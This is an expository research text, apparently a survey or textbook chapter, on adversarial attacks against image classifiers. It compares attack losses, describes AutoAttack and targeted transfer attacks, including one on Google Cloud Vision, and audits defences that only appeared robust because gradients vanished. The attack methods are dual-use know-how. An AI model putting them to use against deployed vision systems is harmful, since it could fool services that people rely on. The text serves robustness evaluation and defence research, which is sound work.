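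### Seven objectives on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in a targeted attack that looks for the smallest L2 change. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimised a sum of the distance and the loss, but they put the balancing constant c on the loss. They attacked 1,000 MNIST instances, searching over 20 values of c for each and taking 10,000 optimisation steps per value. These are the results for randomly chosen target classes:

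| Loss | Average L2 change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Largest other probability minus the target's | 3.22 | 44% |
| Smoothed version of that difference | 3.47 | 44% |
| A second logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit margin | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed logit margin | 3.53 | 100% |

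The averages include only successful attacks, which makes the losses that failed on the harder images look better than they should. Cross-entropy was the worst of the four losses that always succeeded, not of all seven, as Carlini and Wagner say. Its changes were 25% larger than those of the margin loss. It also did worse than the margin loss with two other ways of keeping pixels in the valid range, and when the target was the easiest or hardest one instead of a random one.

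Carlini and Wagner attribute the difference to the size of the gradient. They report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the attack would then be about a million times too large later, so the attack would greedily lower the loss regardless of the distance.

This explanation fits losses that use the target's probability directly, because a probability of one in a million has a slope of only about one millionth. In cross-entropy, the logarithm cancels that factor, as the gradient formula shows, so the slope with respect to the target's logit only changes from almost −1 at the clean image to −0.5 at the boundary with a single rival.

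The second logarithmic loss is further evidence against the explanation. Its printed formula, −log(2p_t − 2), is probably a misprint for −log(2p_t), because 2p_t − 2 is never positive. If so, the loss differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and has the same gradient, yet its average change was 3.58, compared with 4.35 for cross-entropy. Some other detail of the set-up must then have caused the difference, perhaps the test for success used in the search over c. Carlini and Wagner's experiment is good evidence that the margin loss works well, but not that the logarithm causes a slow start.

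### The Difference of Logits Ratio

Multiplying every logit by 1,000 also multiplies the margin loss by 1,000. Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could therefore still hide the gradient, and they propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong. If class 1 is the true class, DLR is −0.67 for logits of 6, 2 and 0, and also for logits of 600, 200 and 0. DLR needs at least three classes, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* used only the numerator, which is the margin loss.

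The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. At logits of 6, 2 and 0, the slopes of DLR with respect to the three logits are −0.06, 0.17 and −0.11, so lowering the third logit raises the loss more than lowering the true class's logit by the same amount. In the two-pixel image from earlier, a DLR attack brightens both pixels. With a step of 0.1, this narrows the gap between the first two logits by 0.1. Attacks that use cross-entropy or the margin loss darken the first pixel instead, which narrows the gap by 0.3.

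As the gap closes, the slope for the third class shrinks to zero and DLR's direction approaches that of the margin loss. DLR can therefore give a poor attack direction far from the decision boundary but a good one near it.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein compared the three losses using Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when the loss stops rising often enough, returning each time to the best image found so far. Averaged over 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, the robust accuracy was:

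| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed-step PGD | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered average accuracy by about 4 to 5 points, while improving the step rule lowered it by 1 to 2. However, a few extreme cases strongly affect these averages. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy but less than 1% under DLR, which accounts for about 2 points of the 5.5-point gap between the two losses in the APGD row. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. The choice of loss made little difference for networks trained to resist L2 attacks.

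Since each attack failed badly on some networks, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, which became a standard test of robustness:

- APGD with untargeted cross-entropy, run once.
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, run against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, run against the same number of targets.
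- Square Attack, which makes random changes without using gradients, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the four, never falling more than 12 points short of the best attack on any network, while the cross-entropy attack fell up to 89 points short.

Targeted DLR, which tries several target classes, gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR with five restarts in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The class with the second-highest logit is often not the easiest one to reach, but untargeted margin and DLR losses do not direct the attack toward any other.

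Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy in the set partly because it did best against randomised defences, whose outputs vary between runs on the same image, beating DLR in all nine tests. Against one of these defences, robust accuracy was 7.19% under cross-entropy and 12.63% under DLR. This may be because randomness can change which class comes second, which abruptly changes the direction of a margin-based attack, whereas the weights in cross-entropy shift gradually.

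### Cross-entropy on rescaled logits

In 2023, Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, kept cross-entropy but rescaled its inputs. Their loss, MIFPE, is

CE(T z/Δ, y)

where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits and T is 1. The attacker treats Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. After the division, the top two logits are always exactly 1 apart, so the true class's probability can't round to 1. For logits of 6, 2 and 0, this has the same effect as a temperature of 4. Unlike the margin loss and DLR, MIFPE still uses every class.

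T-MIFPE, the version from Yu and colleagues (2025), recomputes the best scale T at every step instead of fixing it at 1. With two classes, the best T is about 1.28, where the main term of the gradient is only 3.5% larger than at T = 1. The two versions should therefore perform almost equally.

Both papers attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That explanation is convincing for networks whose logit gaps run into the thousands, but Yu and Xu's measurements suggest another cause for other networks. On a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, the gap between the top two logits never exceeded 10. With a gap of 10 and a single competing class, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes the gradient by only about 0.1%. Switching between 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic also barely changed the measured robustness to ordinary PGD. Yu and Xu conclude that higher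 precision doesn't solve the problem, and the same result suggests that rounding was not the main problem on this network.

Another of their networks, trained with hypersphere embedding, had gaps below 1. Saturation is impossible at such gaps, yet cross-entropy was still the weakest of the three attack losses. Robust accuracy was 61.43% under cross-entropy, 55.35% under the margin loss and 53.85% under MIFPE.

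A more likely explanation for these networks is how cross-entropy distributes weight among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class has a logit of 0.4, its closest rival 0.3, and eight other classes 0. Cross-entropy gives the closest rival only 14% of the weight on wrong classes, although a tiny change would make it the prediction. MIFPE divides the logits by 0.1, which gives 4, 3 and 0, and the rival's share rises to 72%. MIFPE therefore behaves increasingly like the margin loss as the image approaches the boundary, but still gives weight to the other classes when the image is further away.

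Yu and Xu followed individual images that survived a cross-entropy attack but not a MIFPE attack. Under cross-entropy, the logit margin quickly fell almost to zero and then stayed slightly positive. Under MIFPE, it fell smoothly below zero. They attribute the stall under cross-entropy to rounding errors near the boundary, but the weight on the rival classes is large there, and rounding hardly affects it. An attack that spread its effort over too many classes would produce the same pattern.

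Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, also found that both very high and very low confidence can mislead attackers. One of their 19 CIFAR-10 networks never gave any class a probability above 0.51. Under APGD, its robust accuracy was 52.33% with cross-entropy, 47.78% with the margin loss and 21.33% with DLR. Rescaling the logits before softmax lowered the cross-entropy figure to 18.29%. The margin loss targets only the closest rival class and still did poorly, so spreading effort across many classes can't fully explain why cross-entropy did poorly on this network.

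Their own loss, Jitter, rescales the logits, replaces the logarithm with a Euclidean distance, and adds random noise to the outputs so that the attack explores more classes. On the low-confidence network, the noise cut robust accuracy from 18.13% to 7.54%. Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 networks, but on 16 of them it beat the next-best loss by at most 1 percentage point.

### Networks on which cross-entropy does better

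Yu and colleagues tested T-MIFPE on 30 networks using 100-step PGD. The table shows the robust accuracy for seven of them, named by training method. The accuracies in the last column come from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, and were measured with a set of attacks that takes at least 4,900 steps in total.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
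| CIFAR-10, Uncovering Limits | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| CIFAR-10, YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| CIFAR-10, fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| CIFAR-100, progressive hardening | 26.18% | 26.69% | 27.26% | 25.16% | 24.57% |
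| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82% | 86.96% | 87.42% | 86.59% | 82.93% |

On the first network, T-MIFPE came within 0.08 points of AutoAttack with about a fiftieth of the steps. Cross-entropy beat both the margin loss and DLR on 12 of the 30 networks, including all five for MNIST. Schwinn and colleagues found the same on 4 of their 19 networks. Cross-entropy is therefore not always the weakest choice, and how far it trails on average depends partly on which networks the researchers include.

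Yu and Xu suggest that the margin loss and DLR are weaker because they ignore most of the logits. Croce and Hein's results fit this. On networks trained with MMA, YOPO and fast adversarial training, adding target classes to the DLR attack lowered robust accuracy by 8.5, 2.5 and 3.4 points respectively. An attack aimed only at the closest rival class was evidently missing easier targets on these networks, and cross-entropy gives those targets at least some weight.

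Small differences in the T-MIFPE table deserve little trust. Yu and colleagues report improvements over cross-entropy on every network, but for one MNIST network the table lists 93.07% for T-MIFPE and 93.06% for cross-entropy, with a claimed improvement of 0.19 points. They also claim to beat the rival attack GAMA-PGD on every network, although GAMA-PGD has the lower figure on four of them.

The losses may also have been compared under different step-size schedules. The 2023 and 2025 papers describe different schedules, yet their results for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR are identical to the hundredth of a point on every network they share, so Yu and colleagues probably reused the older figures. The schedule can matter more than the refinement they were testing. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, MIFPE reached 29.60% in the 2023 paper and 30.06% in the 2025 paper, where T-MIFPE reached 30.08%.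 On the first network in the table, T-MIFPE's advantage over MIFPE is 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000, and all the 2025 runs used a single random seed.

Even a careful comparison of this kind only ranks attacks, and all of them may miss adversarial examples. On the MMA network, the results for cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and T-MIFPE lie within 2 points of each other, but AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 7% of the images. Such comparisons also can't show why a loss works. MIFPE changes the rounding error, the mix of rival classes and the size of the gradient all at once, so a lower robust accuracy doesn't show how much each change contributed.

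### Combining losses

If cross-entropy and DLR guide an attack well at different stages, using one after the other might work better than either alone. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested this on several image datasets in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026). They used one loss in APGD's short initial phase, which computes a starting gradient, and another in its main phase of repeated steps, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. The table gives the robust accuracy of one network design, WideResNet-28-10, at a budget of 8/255.

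| Loss | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| DLR throughout | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 36.45% |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% |

Using cross-entropy first and then DLR made a stronger attack than the reverse order on every network tested with both. On CIFAR-100, this order came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack, which took nearly six times as long. A refinement that first pushes each image away from its tenth most likely class closed part of the remaining gap.

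Al-Najjar and Jelasity credit the strong initial gradients of cross-entropy. The gradient's length can't be the reason here, because APGD uses only the gradient's sign under an L∞ budget. Its direction is a better explanation, since an attack using DLR can waste its early steps pushing down the third class. The disadvantage of cross-entropy in the main phase also grows with the number of classes, as it would if the loss acted on too many rival classes at once, but the three networks differ in other ways too.

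The choice of untargeted loss hardly matters when the targeted attack is also run. On CIFAR-100, the combined robust accuracy stayed between 38.76% and 38.84% for every untargeted version Al-Najjar and Jelasity added. The hybrid is mainly useful to someone who doesn't have enough compute to run the targeted attack.

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight losses at once, including cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and four formulas that earlier researchers had found by automatic search. The attack keeps a small set of altered versions of each image and scores each loss by the version that does best on it. It then tries to raise a smoothed minimum of the eight scores, so that no score stays low.

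With five altered versions per image, MOS-Attack caused errors on 1.9 to 3.5 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. A fairer comparison is with eight separate attacks, one per loss, counting an image if any of them succeeds. On 17 networks, the two approaches were always within 0.2 points of each other, and MOS-Attack was ahead on 10 while needing fewer altered images.

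On a common scale, all eight losses reached at least three quarters of the best values found for about 61% of the selected CIFAR-10 examples. This overlap helps to explain why an attack with a single loss often comes close to the best result.

A version with only three of the automatically found losses did about as well as the full attack. On one large CIFAR-10 network, the three-loss version succeeded on 33.51% of images, including those the network already misclassified. A version with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR succeeded on 31.19%, less than the 31.43% for cross-entropy alone, so combining losses doesn't always help. The attack gives all the losses equal weight without putting them on a common scale, so the loss with the smallest values can dominate the smoothed minimum.

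### Fooling a network the attacker cannot see

Transferring an adversarial example from a substitute network to an unseen one is much harder when the unseen network must output a particular wrong class. The two networks' decision boundaries differ, so an image that only just reaches the target class on the substitute often fails to reach it on the unseen network. Pushing the image well past the substitute's boundary makes transfer more likely.

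Cross-entropy for the target class is badly suited to targeted transfer attacks because its gradient shrinks once the attack has succeeded on the substitute model. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 images during such an attack on a ResNet-50. The gap between the target's logit and those of other classes grew quickly in the first few steps, then levelled off at about 10. After that, the target's logit and the other logits fell together.

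The attack uses only the sign of the gradient for each step, so a small gradient alone wouldn't stop it. But it also uses momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one. Unless the attacker first normalizes the gradients, the large early ones can determine the sign of the sum long after the current one has become tiny. This may be why the lead stops growing.

Weng and colleagues prevented the stall by dividing the logits by a temperature before computing the loss. They made targeted examples for 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on a different network, a DenseNet-121. The table shows how often the DenseNet-121 output the target class.

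| Loss on the ResNet-50 | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, temperature 0.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 1 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 2 | 34.2% | 62.8% | 67.7% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, temperature 100 | 30.0% | 64.7% | 72.3% |
| Target's logit alone | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% |

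After 20 steps, the ordinary loss was only slightly behind. Between 100 and 300 steps, it gained 2.5 points, while the version with a temperature of 5 gained 7.9.

The last row uses the logit loss, −z_t, whose slope is constant. Weng and colleagues show that cross-entropy at a very high temperature is almost the same loss, which explains why the last two rows are so similar. At that temperature, all 1,000 classes have nearly equal probabilities, and the pushes against them largely cancel out, leaving only the push towards the target. A temperature of 5 did better than either of these losses, so lowering the logits of the strongest competing classes as well as raising the target's seems to help.

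Dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest, as in MIFPE, reached a success rate of 76.5% after 300 steps, with no temperature to tune. It was less reliable when the network considered the target class very unlikely. When the target was the lowest-ranked class, the success rate was 7.0% with ordinary cross-entropy, 23.0% with this rescaling and 58.8% with a temperature of 5. When the target was the second-ranked class, ordinary cross-entropy reached 77.4%.

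The choice of substitute network mattered as much as the loss. With VGG-16, an older design, as the substitute, examples made with ordinary cross-entropy transferred to the DenseNet-121 on 0.3% of images, and those made with the logit loss on 13.9%. With Inception-v3, no single loss that Weng and colleagues tried transferred on more than 3.3% of images. They also made examples using four networks together and submitted 100 of them to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service. The service returned the target class for 15 of the images made with a temperature of 5 and for 16 of those made with the logit loss.

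## Defences that looked robust because the gradient had vanished

Several research groups have published defences that made the loss gradient vanish. The groups tested these defences with attacks that follow the gradient, and reported the attacks' failure as robustness.

### Defensive distillation

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation, a training method that cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Ordinary distillation compresses a large network by training a smaller one on its output probabilities. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size. Carlini and Wagner describe four steps, for which a temperature of 100 worked best:

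1. Train a first network, the teacher, with its logits divided by 100 before softmax.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one".
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at a temperature of 100.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

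Lowering the temperature from 100 to 1 after training flattens the gradient. To give confident probabilities when its logits are divided by 100, the second network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual, and these are no longer scaled down when the network is used. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence and found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) rose from 5.8 to 482.

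Suppose the top two logits differ by 500. During training, softmax receives a gap of 5, which gives a confidence of 0.993 if there are only two classes. In use, softmax receives the full gap of 500, and the second class's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. This is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent, so every entry of the untargeted gradient rounds to zero.

Papernot and colleagues had tested the defence with an attack that uses the slopes of the output probabilities to choose a few pixels to change. These slopes also round to zero. On MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100, so the network appeared to become steadily more robust as the temperature rose.

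Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits instead, using their margin loss, and succeeded on every image. The table gives the average change they needed to reach a randomly chosen target class.

| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
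| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |

When Carlini and Wagner varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, its correlation with the L2 change needed to fool the network was −0.05. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly too harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation increased the L2 change needed by about 80%, but the larger change still averages less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps.

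They also broke the defence without using its gradient. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and raised the target class's lead until the examples transferred. Nearly all of them fooled another ordinary network at a lead of 20 and a distilled one at a lead of 40.

According to the gradient formula, a targeted attack should not have needed any of this. The gradient's entry for the target class is p_t − 1, which is almost exactly −1 at the start, however large the logits are. Carlini and Wagner's explanation that the gradient is zero fits attacks that use the slopes of the probabilities. It also fits software that computes the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because the target's probability has already rounded to zero.

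Later measurements support this reading. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with the basic iterative method, using a perturbation budget of 3/255. The untargeted version succeeded on 93.5% of images for an ordinary network and 15.0% for a distilled one. The targeted version succeeded on 57.4% for the ordinary network and 57.2% for the distilled one, so distillation gave almost no protection against it.

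Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method failed on distilled networks, even after the attacker divided the logits by the training temperature. Saturation can't be the reason, because the division removes it. Perhaps the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss a full step away, which would defeat a single-step attack but not an iterated one. Carlini and Wagner did not test this, and write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon".

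The method was already weak on their ordinary MNIST network, where it reached a random target class for only 42% of images, even when they tried every step length. Its failure may also depend on the set-up, since Tuna and colleagues found that the targeted version did about as well on a distilled CIFAR-10 network (21.4%) as on an ordinary one (22.8%).

### One network at four scales

Atzmon and colleagues, in *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), trained networks by controlling the surfaces on which an output takes a fixed value, including the decision boundary. Their networks resisted PGD with cross-entropy. While revising the paper, they found that PGD with the margin loss was a much stronger attack, and they added it to their evaluation. Under that attack, their networks were only about as robust as earlier ones.

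Croce and Hein later attacked the CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.031:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.30% |
| PGD with cross-entropy, in six versions | 78.94% for each version |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradient | 47.99% |
| APGD with DLR | 44.50% |
| APGD with the margin loss | About 40% |
| AutoAttack | 40.22% |

The six versions of PGD used three step sizes, with and without momentum. The largest step was 20 times the smallest, but the result was the same to the hundredth of a point. Changing the step size normally changes the result at least slightly, so the attack was probably not moving the images in any useful direction. Because Atzmon and colleagues had already reported the margin-loss result, 43.17%, the audit lowered their published figure by only 3 points.

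Croce and Hein used the same network in their rescaling experiment. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images. The gradient was almost entirely zero until they rescaled the logits, and the attack then became much stronger.

This is the clearest evidence that vanishing gradients can produce false robustness. Rescaling leaves every prediction unchanged, so all four versions have the same adversarial examples, and any difference in their measured robust accuracy is measurement error.

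Atzmon and colleagues blame the weakness on large gradients at the decision boundary. The two explanations are compatible, because logits that change steeply at the boundary can be far apart a short distance from it, which saturates the softmax.

### A missing sign

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences and got past all of them. One was a detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu and colleagues, 2019). The detector accepts an image only if random noise barely changes the network's probabilities and an attack needs few steps to change the predicted class. The step count is meant to catch adversarial images that an attacker has pushed far past the decision boundary to make them stable under noise.

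Hu and colleagues reported that PGD with a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. Success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most, so Tramèr and colleagues read the code. They found that the attack added the raw gradient to the image instead of its sign.

The cross-entropy gradient can have a length of 10⁻⁵ or less when the network is confident, and close to 1 when the top two classes are nearly tied. The length of the margin loss's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. If each step is the gradient times a fixed multiplier, an image with a gradient of length 10⁻⁵ moves 100,000 times more slowly than one with a gradient of length 1, so the attack runs out of steps before the image has changed much. These small gradients were not zero, unlike those of a distilled network,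 so taking their sign would have made them useful.

Hu and colleagues told the auditors that they had left out the sign on purpose. The omission also affected the defence, because the detector counted steps with the same unsigned attack. The count therefore depended heavily on the size of the gradient and was a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better if it had used the standard attack.

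To get past the detector, the attack first made a confident adversarial example with 100 signed steps. It then searched along the straight line between that example and the original image for a point that passed both tests.

### Flattening the outputs on purpose

To block both targeted and untargeted attacks, Tuna and colleagues passed every logit through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, or through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. They then applied softmax to the results. During training, they first divided the logits by a temperature of 20 for MNIST or 50 for CIFAR-10. They skipped this division at prediction time.

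By the chain rule, the sigmoid multiplies each logit's gradient by s(1 − s), where s is its output. During training at a temperature of 50, a logit of 200 is divided by 50 to give 4, so s is 0.982 and the factor is 0.018. At prediction time the sigmoid receives the full 200, so s rounds to exactly 1 and the factor is zero.

With ten classes, the highest possible softmax confidence is 0.232 with the sigmoid and 0.450 with tanh, so the softmax itself does not saturate here. A tester who looked only for confidences near 1 would miss the problem.

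Tuna and colleagues ran six attacks. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3/255, or a roughly equivalent L2 budget for the last two:

| Attack | Ordinary network | With sigmoid | With tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step, untargeted | 72.4% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| One signed step, targeted | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Iterated signed steps, untargeted | 93.5% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Iterated signed steps, targeted | 57.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
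| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest estimated boundary | 99.98% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

Saturation can account for all of these results, and Tuna and colleagues say that their method works by zeroing the gradient. Carlini and Wagner's attack normally avoids saturation by using the logits, but here it worked on the squeezed values. Tuna and colleagues credit the added non-linearity for the resistance to DeepFool, but that attack relies on the slopes of the class scores, which the squeezing had also flattened.

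An attacker who knows the weights could delete the squeezing function and run any standard attack on the original logits. Sigmoid and tanh preserve order, so deleting them does not change which class has the highest logit, apart from ties caused by rounding. Tuna and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the network but does not modify it, and they ran no transfer or gradient-free attack. Their experiments are good evidence that the gradient is flat, but do not show whether a small change to the image can alter the prediction.

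### High-temperature training without a teacher

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks on ordinary labels at temperatures up to 100, then tested and attacked them at temperature 1. The method is defensive distillation without the teacher. They used 20-step PGD with cross-entropy and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

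| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

Xuan and colleagues describe the improvement under PGD as enormous robustness to untargeted gradient attacks. But at a training temperature of 100, the other attack made the network misclassify most of the images it had still classified correctly under PGD. The remaining accuracy of 37.32% probably still overstates the network's robustness, because the same attack left the ordinary network with 19.19% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to zero.

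Saturation could explain nearly all of the PGD result. Robust accuracy jumped from under 1% to 91% when the temperature tripled, as one would expect if the logit gaps had crossed a rounding threshold. Attacking a network trained at a temperature of 100 with the temperature set to 1 weakens the gradient, because softmax then receives the enlarged logits without their being divided by 100. Xuan and colleagues argue instead that attacking at 1 avoids weakening the gradient.

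Another explanation they offer is that a network trained at a high temperature places each image at a similar distance from every wrong class, so an untargeted attack has no obvious wrong class to aim for. Their measurements show this even spacing. They add that when the network is confident, the gradient hardly involves the true class and mostly pulls the image towards the other classes.

That happens only through the rounding error described earlier, when the true class's gradient entry is zero but the others are not. They also found that PGD barely changed the logits of these networks, as would happen if the attack were stuck.

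Xuan and colleagues concede that the networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also set aside DLR and FAB, arguing that these attacks select a target class and so are not truly untargeted. The distinction doesn't help a defender, because an image that reaches a chosen wrong class is still misclassified. Repeating PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would show how much of the robustness is real, but they do not report that test.

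Some of the benefits they found can't come from saturation. On CIFAR-100 images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 50.7% when the training temperature rose from 1 to 10, and measuring this accuracy requires no gradient. Combining high temperatures with adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.6% to 49.2%, but they tested that combination only with 20-step PGD, so it needs the same check.

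### Telling a flat gradient from a stable prediction

The quickest check for a vanished gradient is to count the entries that are exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant and rerunning the attack is almost as easy, and if robust accuracy falls, the first figure was too high.

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss also exposes saturation in softmax. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, this change alone brought the measured robust accuracy down to the level found with AutoAttack. For a network trained by adversarial interpolation, however, Croce and Hein measured about 69% with cross-entropy, 64% with the margin loss and 36% with AutoAttack, so saturation can explain little of the drop from 69% to 36%.

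Attacking with a very large budget is another useful test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same grey, so a ten-class network's accuracy should be about 10% at most. Verma and Swami reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget for a defence that combines several networks through an error-correcting code. They took the fall in accuracy at large budgets as evidence that their defence did not depend on masked gradients.

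Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion and traced the cause to the code. The defence applied a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax in turn, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm, which made the gradient numerically unstable. When they removed the unnecessary operations and used the margin loss, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class, with five random starts, brought it below 5%.

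Gradient-free attacks can reveal problems that rescaling would miss. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between plateaus and its local slope is a poor guide to where it rises. Square Attack reduced one such network's robust accuracy to 20.4%, compared with 40.0% for APGD with cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step and reduced another network's robust accuracy from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

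Transfer attacks also avoid the defended network's gradient, but they are informative only when they succeed. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

Sometimes the gradient is fine, but the attack stops too early. The original evaluation of an ensemble defence used ten attack steps and reported a robust accuracy of 48%. Tripling the step size lowered it to 26%, and using 250 steps lowered it to 10%.

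None of these checks can prove that a network is robust, but some defences withstand attacks better than others. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy under attack of one classifier, built from adversarially trained detectors, from 55% to 37%. Doubling the attack's steps and using ten random starts lowered it by only about one more point. They saw no sign of masked gradients and thought a much stronger attack unlikely, so much of the remaining robustness is probably real.

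Audits can't show how common false robustness is, because auditors choose which defences to examine and are most suspicious of surprisingly good results. Even Tramèr and colleagues, who did not select their thirteen defences by outcome, wanted each to illustrate a different idea and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as another.

In Croce and Hein's broader audit, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 48 out of 49 non-random networks, 13 of them by more than 10 points. On four of those 13, APGD with cross-entropy was enough to bring accuracy below 9%, so the original tests had failed for a reason other than the choice of loss. On ten of the 49 networks, cross-entropy alone left robust accuracy more than 10 points above AutoAttack's figure. The sample still covers only defences from recent papers for which Croce and Hein could obtain a trained network or working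 code.

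## Training experiments that change the loss or the data

To make a network robust, and not just hide its gradient, a defender has to change how it trains. Some methods keep cross-entropy and change the training images, while others change the labels or the loss instead.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version of it that an attacker could submit. Mądry and colleagues made this objective standard:

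minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of max_{‖δ‖≤ε} CE(x + δ, y)

For each batch of images, the algorithm runs a PGD attack against the current weights (the inner maximum), then takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on the altered images (the outer minimum). With ten attack steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

The inner maximum can put a floor under the loss. Suppose the training set has one image of class A at position 0 on a line and one of class B at position 1. Ordinary training can separate them with ever-growing confidence, so the loss approaches zero. Now give the attacker a budget of 0.6. The first image can move up to 0.6 and the second can move down to 0.4, so both can reach any point between 0.4 and 0.6. If the model gives class A a probability of r at such a point, the attacker can raise the average loss to at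 least

−½ ln r − ½ ln(1 − r)

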